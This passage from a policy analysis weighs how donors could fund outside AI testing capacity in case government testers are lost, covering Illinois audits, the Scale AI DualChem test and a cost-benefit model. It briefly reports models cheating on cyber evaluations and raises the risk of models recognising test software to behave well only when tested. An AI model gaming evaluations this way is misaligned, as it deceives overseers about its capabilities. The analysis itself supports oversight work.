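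The law first requires a developer to publish a safety framework covering how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators. The auditor then checks whether the company follows that framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, bad publicity will probably matter more than the fine.

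None of this needs a federal agency or an appropriation. Developers pay for the audits and must have them every year, whoever is president. If ten companies each paid $1 million a year, they would together spend as much as the US institute's appropriation. The actual number of companies and the price are unknown, but even a small audit market could support a useful number of specialists.

But the law supports evaluators only indirectly. An auditor checks a company against its own promises, so a developer with a vague framework can pass easily. Much of the work could consist of reading documents and interviewing staff, which a large accounting firm could do without running a model. An auditor would need expertise in testing models only if the framework promises serious tests and the auditor looks closely enough to judge them. For example, judging a company's test of whether a model helps with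 pathogens requires knowledge of biology.

It is also unclear how much the public will see. Carahsoft, a reseller of government technology, says the developer must publish both a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. MS Law Group says the public gets the summary and regulators get the redacted version. Outsiders would learn much more from a redacted report than from a summary the company could shape.

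### The difference from California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose what they do, but don't require anyone outside the company to check it. Advocates pushed for audits in both laws but didn't get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
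|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

Disclosure rules can create some work for evaluators. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer's transparency report in Illinois has to include the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. A company might hire an evaluator to avoid the embarrassment of reporting that none took part, but it can comply without hiring one, so only the audit clause guarantees that someone gets hired.

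Disclosure laws can also protect whistleblowers. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. If every outside evaluator lost access, employees might be the only people left who could say that a published framework was false.

### Auditors who want to be hired again

SB 315 reportedly bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the customer, and other developers will notice.

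The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists. Industrial plants there normally hired their own environmental auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. A pollution reading is far easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's controls, so bias could be harder to catch in AI audits. The remedies would still transfer fairly well, but Illinois has adopted neither random assignment nor a common fund.

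The evaluators with the strictest rules on independence may also earn nothing under SB 315. METR, for example, couldn't sell audits without dropping its rule against accepting payment for evaluations. The income would go instead to commercial firms such as Apollo Research, or to auditors new to the field. Funders who value METR's kind of independence therefore can't count on audit income to support it.

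### Licensed verifiers and federal override

The draft Great American AI Act would create similar demand nationwide. Transformer reports that the US institute would license and oversee private "independent verification organizations", which would audit models. A developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

A license could keep out incompetent or captive auditors, because a firm that approved everything would risk losing it. But the plan is a weak protection against political interference, because the verifiers would depend on the unit they are supposed to back up. An administration that wanted to weaken outside testing could refuse licenses, delay them, or grant them to friendly firms. If the institute lost its staff, nobody would be left to process applications.

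If the draft's three-year override of state AI laws took effect in 2027 and covered Illinois's audit clause, auditors would lose the customers they expected in 2028 and 2029 and would need a working federal licensing system to replace that business. Firms deciding now whether to hire specialists know this, so the proposed override could slow the market's growth even if it never passes.

The November elections made it less likely that Congress will override state laws, but the administration can still challenge them in court. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to do that. MultiState says the field has roughly a year and a half from SB 315's passage to build up auditing expertise. A lawsuit would take longer than a statute and might fail, but it could keep the law in doubt for much of that time.

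### Scale AI and the DualChem test

In February 2025, when its staff expected mass dismissals, the US institute entered a research agreement with Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers and governments. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and knowledge but can't pay the partner, so the institute got help that didn't depend on its budget.

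Their first joint test came out in October 2026. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about practical chemistry, such as how to design, make and purify a substance. Chemists wrote them so that the same question could come from a student or from someone planning harm. Government experts helped decide what the test should cover, and Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry.

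Scale ran the test on more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. The assisted chemists did no better than the average model alone, so some may have copied the model's answers. The test also can't show whether the chemists would have succeeded in a laboratory.

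The findings on safeguards are more worrying. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing to help. The models' severity ratings for each risk also agreed poorly with the experts'.

The partnership clearly benefited the institute. It outlasted two name changes and several leadership changes, and it brought in chemists whom the institute might have struggled to recruit during a federal hiring freeze. Scale also published results for frontier models months after officials had reportedly told the institute to stop its own model reports. Publishing under a partner's name can evidently keep some findings public when a government unit cannot publish them itself. But the work was slow: the first test took about 20 months, and many of the models on the market when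 it began were out of date by the end.

Scale would also keep its skills if the institute were lost. A company with several government customers is less exposed to the loss of any one of them. *Scale and IMDA Launch First AI Benchmark Under MOU* (Sehwag, November 2026) presents a similar project, run with Singapore's media and technology regulator, that tested 19 models on 1,860 legal scenarios.

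But Scale has a commercial interest in its findings. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough and that independent assessments can help policymakers and buyers. The page ends with an invitation to contact Scale's sales team. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field to give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity", but that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. If the government relied on Scale for every test, it would gradually lose the staff who can tell a good test from a bad one.

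Scale's ownership makes this worse. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the research agreement. There is no sign that the purchase affected DualChem, and the government's part in choosing the subject offers some protection. Still, a company nearly half-owned by one developer is a poor choice to judge that developer or its rivals. Fenkell said Scale had kept the questions out of models' training data, which is good practice. But if only Scale holds them, the institute would need Scale's permission to run its own test again.

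### Which protections would fail together

The table applies four plausible shocks to these protections and to the nonprofits.

| Shock | Nonprofits | UK AISI | Illinois audits | Scale partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers stop cooperating | Lose unreleased models | Loses unreleased models | Continue, because the law requires them | Continues on public models |
| The White House turns against outside testing | Lose official backing; export controls | Export controls | Lawsuits, or an override by Congress | The institute ends the agreement |
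| AI companies' revenue collapses | Some donors have less to give | Little direct effect | Fewer companies over the threshold | Scale loses customers |
| Shared test methods stop working | Misleading results | Misleading results | Auditors approve weak tests | Misleading results |

The most immediate damage would come if developers refused access. Nonprofits, UK AISI and the US institute all depend on voluntary access from the same few companies, so a refusal would stop all three from testing new models at once. Having more evaluators doesn't protect against this, and it even makes it easier for a developer to refuse one and point to another.

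A hostile White House could weaken some of these protections faster than others. The institute could end a research agreement quickly, and an export control can take effect within days. Removing the Illinois audits would take a court victory or an act of Congress. UK AISI would keep its money and staff and could still test models that anyone can download, but it could lose access to the unreleased American models that make its work most valuable.

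Shared methods are a less obvious weakness. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, much as GPT-5.6 Sol had in METR's. The two evaluators also share software, which saves money and makes their results comparable. But if a model learns to recognise that software and behave well during tests, several evaluators could reach the same wrong conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation.

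The Illinois audits share the fewest causes of failure with the other three, because they don't depend on a developer's goodwill or a federal budget. But they don't start until 2028, so throughout 2027 anyone outside a developer will still need its permission to test its unreleased models.

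## How much reserve capacity is worth paying for

A donor who fears that a government will lose its AI testers can pay for evaluators outside government, help the agency itself, or spend the money on something else. Money is less scarce for this work than in most fields where charities stand in for the state. The largest funder of AI safety work expects to commit more than $1 billion to it in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is about a hundred times the US institute's appropriation. It is harder to judge how much another outside evaluator would add.

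### What funders have paid for, and why

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It says it grew so fast because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want organizations in the field to be big enough to use the money. They add that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years. This is especially true of a reserve, which is useful only if it exists before the agency fails.

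Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, says its 2026 call for proposals supports research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund aims to enable independent, standardized evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, including one that compares how well people carry out cyber operations with and without AI tools. None of these funders mentions that a government might lose its own testers.

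*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, sorts five grants under "capacity" and "durability". It includes durability because governments can dismantle the institutions that use evaluations. Only one of the five grants, for polling and press work by a British think tank, was meant to protect a testing agency, UK AISI. Founders Pledge argued that political support for UK AISI had weakened and that defending it would cost far less than rebuilding it. A few months later, the Treasury promised UK AISI another £120 million. The danger may have been smaller than Founders Pledge thought, or the institute's defenders may have helped.

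| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | Expanding its technical research |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68m for three years | Benchmarks, data, economics of AI |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $10m | AI evaluation and testing |
| AI Safety Fund | 11 grantees | Over $5m in total | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents |
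| Founders Pledge | FAR.AI, Apart Research, EvalEval Coalition | $763,000 in total | Tests of AI manipulation; comparable results |
| Founders Pledge | Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordinating about 130 organizations |
| Founders Pledge | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Defending Britain's AI safety institutions |

The RAND grant dates from September 2025 and appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a copy of Coefficient's grant records.

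### A simple model

Suppose a public testing unit does work worth V dollars a year, and each year the government has a probability p of losing the unit. If rebuilding takes T0 years and nobody does the work in the meantime, the expected loss from one year's risk is pVT0.

A reserve shortens the rebuilding to T1 years, because a new agency can hire people who have stayed in practice. While the agency is gone, the reserve does a share f of its work and leaves 1 − f undone. It may also raise the chance of loss by d, if officials find it easier to cut a unit that seems to have a substitute. The expected loss becomes (p + d)V(1 − f)T1. The reserve does some good in normal years too, worth B, and it costs C a year. Its net yearly benefit is:

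pVT0 − (p + d)V(1 − f)T1 + B − C

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. Let p be 0.2, V $50 million, T0 three years, T1 one and a half years, f 0.4 and d 0.05. Without a reserve, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 × 3, or $30 million. With one, it is 0.25 × 50 × 0.6 × 1.5, or $11.25 million. The reserve is therefore worth $18.75 million a year before counting B and C, so it would be worth buying at $10 million a year even if it achieved nothing in normal years.

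The result changes if developers won't let the reserve test unreleased models. In the worst case, f falls to zero. Rebuilding would probably also take longer, say two and a half years, because testers who never see the newest models fall behind. The benefit before counting B and C is then −$1.25 million.

| Benefit before B and C | Rebuilding takes 1.5 years | Rebuilding takes 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
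| Reserve does 40% of the work | $18.75m | $11.25m |
| Reserve does none of the work | $11.25m | −$1.25m |

Losing access is less serious if the reserve's staff keep their skills. They could do so partly by testing open-weight models, which requires no permission, so f is unlikely to be zero. But a donor who pays for testers without asking what they will be able to test could easily end up near the bottom right of the table.

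Access also determines how much the donor needs to worry that the reserve will encourage cuts. In the favorable case, the reserve would do net harm only if d reached about 0.47, more than tripling the yearly chance of loss. In the unfavorable case, a d of 0.04 is enough. These thresholds don't depend on V, the number people are most likely to disagree about.

### What the model leaves out

The formula counts a new loss every year, even when the unit is already gone. A more careful version counts a loss only when there is a unit to lose. The long-run share of time without a unit is then pT/(1 + pT), where T is the rebuilding time. If there is a reserve, p + d replaces p. This lowers the favorable result from $18.75 million to about $10.6 million and moves the unfavorable one to about −$0.5 million. The signs stay the same, but the simple version makes the reserve look almost twice as valuable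 as it should in the favorable case.

Losses are also usually partial. In 2026 the US institute kept testing but reportedly stopped publishing reviews of American models. For a partial loss, f should be the share of the missing work that outsiders can do. That share could be fairly high for public reporting, since METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of the halt.

The model assumes that f doesn't depend on what happens to the agency, but developers might turn away government and nonprofit testers together. It also gives every year the same value. If Coefficient's staff are right about how soon transformative AI may come, a three-year gap could cover most of the period that matters, and a reserve that takes two years to build would be ready too late. Both problems are reasons to pay existing evaluators rather than found new ones, since existing evaluators can already show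 what access they have.

### Does private money invite governments to withdraw?

Charities have long had the worry behind d. An opinion piece in HeraldNet calls it a "catch-22" for nonprofits that try to close gaps left by government. There is decent evidence that private money does displace government funding. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, studied more than 1,000 American public colleges and estimated that each dollar of private gifts displaced 83 cents of state funding. At two-year colleges the figure was $1.10, so a gift left the college slightly worse off.

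Foreign aid for health shows a similar but weaker pattern. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, defended an estimate that governments cut their own health spending by 46 cents for every aid dollar they received. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, used data from 105 countries and found a much smaller effect. A 1% rise in aid paid through the government was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending, both relative to the size of the economy. At the average spending levels in their sample, that is roughly 16 cents per dollar. They found no fall when the aid went through charities or companies, though they caution that their results did not hold in every check.

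The college gifts and the aid that displaced spending went to public bodies, so they are better evidence about donating to the US institute than about funding METR. The aid studies are more reassuring for outside evaluators, but Federspiel and Borghi suggest that governments don't adjust to outside aid because they can't see it clearly. Members of Congress can see METR clearly, since its president has testified to them. These studies also measure changes in spending, while d is a change in the chance of losing a whole unit.

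Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, proposed as a hypothesis to test that governments are less likely to withdraw when aid extends their programmes than when it duplicates them. If they are right, a donor faces a trade-off, because a reserve that copies the agency's tests has the highest f and probably also the highest d.

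Donors can also say openly what they can't do. The Center for Global Development advises foundations to acknowledge publicly that they can't replace government aid, partly because of its scale. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review makes the same case for science. Philanthropy gave an estimated $16.7 billion in 2022, while the proposed 2026 budget would have cut $30.5 billion from four agencies. The argument from scale fails for AI testing, because donors have far more money than the institute does. They would have to point instead to the government's classified knowledge and official authority.

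For now d is probably small. The administration asked for a larger institute budget for 2027 while private money for evaluation was growing, and none of the reported reasons for the halt in publication involves nonprofits. But d could rise if budgets tighten. Murray and colleagues also noted that nobody knows whether governments restore their spending when aid falls, so if a donor leaves after a government has withdrawn its own money, there may be no funding left.

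### Would advocacy do more per dollar?

Advocacy can look cheap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $1 million campaign raises the chance of the institute getting its requested $17 million increase by ten percentage points. The campaign would bring in an average of $1.7 million of public money in the first year, and more if Congress kept the increase. In the model, cutting the risk p by one percentage point is worth $1.5 million a year when there is no reserve. At those values, the $100,000 British grant would need to lower the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point for one year to pay for itself.

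With a good reserve in place, the same one-point cut is worth only $450,000, because losing the agency does less damage. Advocacy and reserve capacity are therefore partial substitutes, so a donor who has already funded one well should expect less benefit from funding the other.

Campaigns may not have the effect this argument assumes. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), for instance, urged the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to fully fund NIST's AI work. But the White House already wanted a bigger budget for the institute, and advocates for AI testing can't do much about the wider deadlock that has held up the money.

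The worst damage of 2026 also didn't come from the budget, so a campaign for a legal duty to publish would have addressed the problem more directly. American private foundations generally can't earmark grants for lobbying, but they can give general support to charities that lobby. Coefficient, the biggest donor, recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it evidently intends to work on policy itself.

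A donor could also give to the agency directly. Lemos and Charles point out in *Patriotic Philanthropy* that American law bans gifts to officials in order to keep private agendas out of public decisions, but lets private parties give to the government itself. Britain has invited such help for a research fund led by UK AISI, whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). For the US institute, direct gifts look like the worst available option. The officials who can silence the testers would control the gift, the college studies suggest that Congress might give less in response, and money from anyone with a stake in a tested company would damage trust in the results.

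### Do nonprofits drain the agency of staff?

The best example of a staff drain comes from Britain. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of his alignment team are among the founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. That team had run UK AISI's research fund, which had grown to £30 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says its pay is well above nonprofit and academic norms. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and admits that it may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers.

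In the model, Resolution reduces V without adding much to f, because it does alignment research and doesn't plan to test models for governments. Generous grants for related work can shrink the supply of testers, which matters to donors who want a reserve. The public loss may be smaller than it looks, since Irving's team might do better research with more money and fewer civil service rules.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hires from top doctoral programmes, another nonprofit and METR's own contractors, and does not mention government testers. Nonprofits also train people whom governments later employ. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says alumni of MATS, which trains about 100 researchers a year, make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. MATS's *Financial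 Transparency* lists about $15.5 million from Coefficient in 2025.

A tester who leaves the US institute for METR is still available to a future agency, and may publish more. The move preserves some capacity if the tester would otherwise have joined an AI company, but reduces it somewhat if they would have stayed in government. Because of the US institute's low pay and recent turmoil, its testers are more likely than UK AISI's to have otherwise left for a company.

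Donors can reduce the harm by paying for staff to move back and forth between agencies and nonprofits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from eligible nonprofits for up to two years at a time, with the two organizations sharing the salary. A grant could cover the nonprofit's share and hold the person's job open. The agency would have a tester for as long as the arrangement lasted, and the tester could return to the nonprofit if it fell through.

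### What to put in a grant

A reserve's funding should last longer than the gap it is meant to cover. If rebuilding an agency takes three years, a one-year grant could run out when the reserve is needed most. Many current grants are too short. Schmidt Sciences offers grants of one to three years, and Coefficient's call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, describes typical grants of one to two years. Coefficient's three-year commitment to Epoch AI is a better pattern. Epoch AI's *Support us* records a $22.7 million payment in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total, so Coefficient seems to be paying in yearly instalments. Renewing such a grant when it has two years left would ensure that at least two years of funding always remain.

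Coefficient guaranteed $108 million of Resolution's grant and made the other $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. A donor could instead tie the conditional part to the loss of a public agency. An evaluator might receive $6 million every year and another $6 million in any year when government testing stopped. If that happened in one year out of four, the average cost would be $7.5 million a year. The guaranteed part has to cover permanent staff and security, because an evaluator can't recruit a good team in a month. Conditional money works better for computing power and contractors.

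Having several funders is safer, but they need to be independent of each other. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a table of best guesses, forecasts that Coefficient will provide more than half of the field's philanthropic money in 2026. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, raised over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution, by contrast, started with only one funder. The bulletin also forecasts about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so evaluators who refuse money linked to developers could not accept it.

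Control of a pooled fund can also change. The AI Safety Fund began under an outside manager, the Meridian Institute. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, took over the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators independently of the companies. A donor could help start such a body, provided its charter specified who would take over if it closed.

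Archiving tests is cheap, but the archive needs upkeep. Founders Pledge says the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers don't record the conditions. The EvalEval Coalition has written a common format for results, which the US institute has adopted. The coalition's $63,000 grant pays for a public dashboard. Old results in that format would let a rebuilt agency compare new models with earlier ones. Secret test questions can't go on a public dashboard, so the grant could require a second organization to keep a protected copy that a successor agency may use.

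Access agreed in advance is probably the most valuable term. In the example, the reserve is worth about $1.9 million more a year for each additional tenth of the agency's work it can do. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) warned that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access and that rising security requirements would tighten them. Resolution adds that a company may be unable to share a model if others also decide who gets access, which has become more plausible since the export controls on Anthropic.

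An agreement could name the kinds of models covered, how long before release the evaluator gets them, what the evaluator may publish, and how much notice a developer must give before withdrawing. It could also widen access automatically if government testing stops. Donors can pay for the lawyers and the security that developers will demand, but they can't make a developer sign. If no developer will sign, donors should value the reserve as though f were close to zero.

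### When to spend more or less

Writing down the triggers beforehand helps, because a donor who decides in the middle of a crisis will lose time. The thresholds in this table are suggestions.

| Sign | What changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent director for 90 days, or a halt to public reports | p rises, or part of V has gone | Release conditional money for public tests |
| Several senior testers leave within a few months | p and T0 rise | Offer fellowships that keep them in the field |
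| A developer signs lasting access terms | f rises | Pay for more testers and computing power |
| Developers turn nonprofits away | f falls | Move money to open-weight testing and advocacy |
| Officials cite nonprofits as a reason for cuts | d rises | Explain publicly what nonprofits can't do |
| The agency gets a larger budget and reports on American models again | p falls | Keep only what is useful in normal years |

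Both parts of the first sign had appeared at the US institute by November 2026, which is a reason to release some money now, preferably for public reports on American models.

Press forecasts are a poor basis for deciding when to spend the reserve. A donor who had spent all of it in response to the headlines of February 2025 would have hired for an emergency that didn't happen, possibly by recruiting testers who still had their agency jobs.
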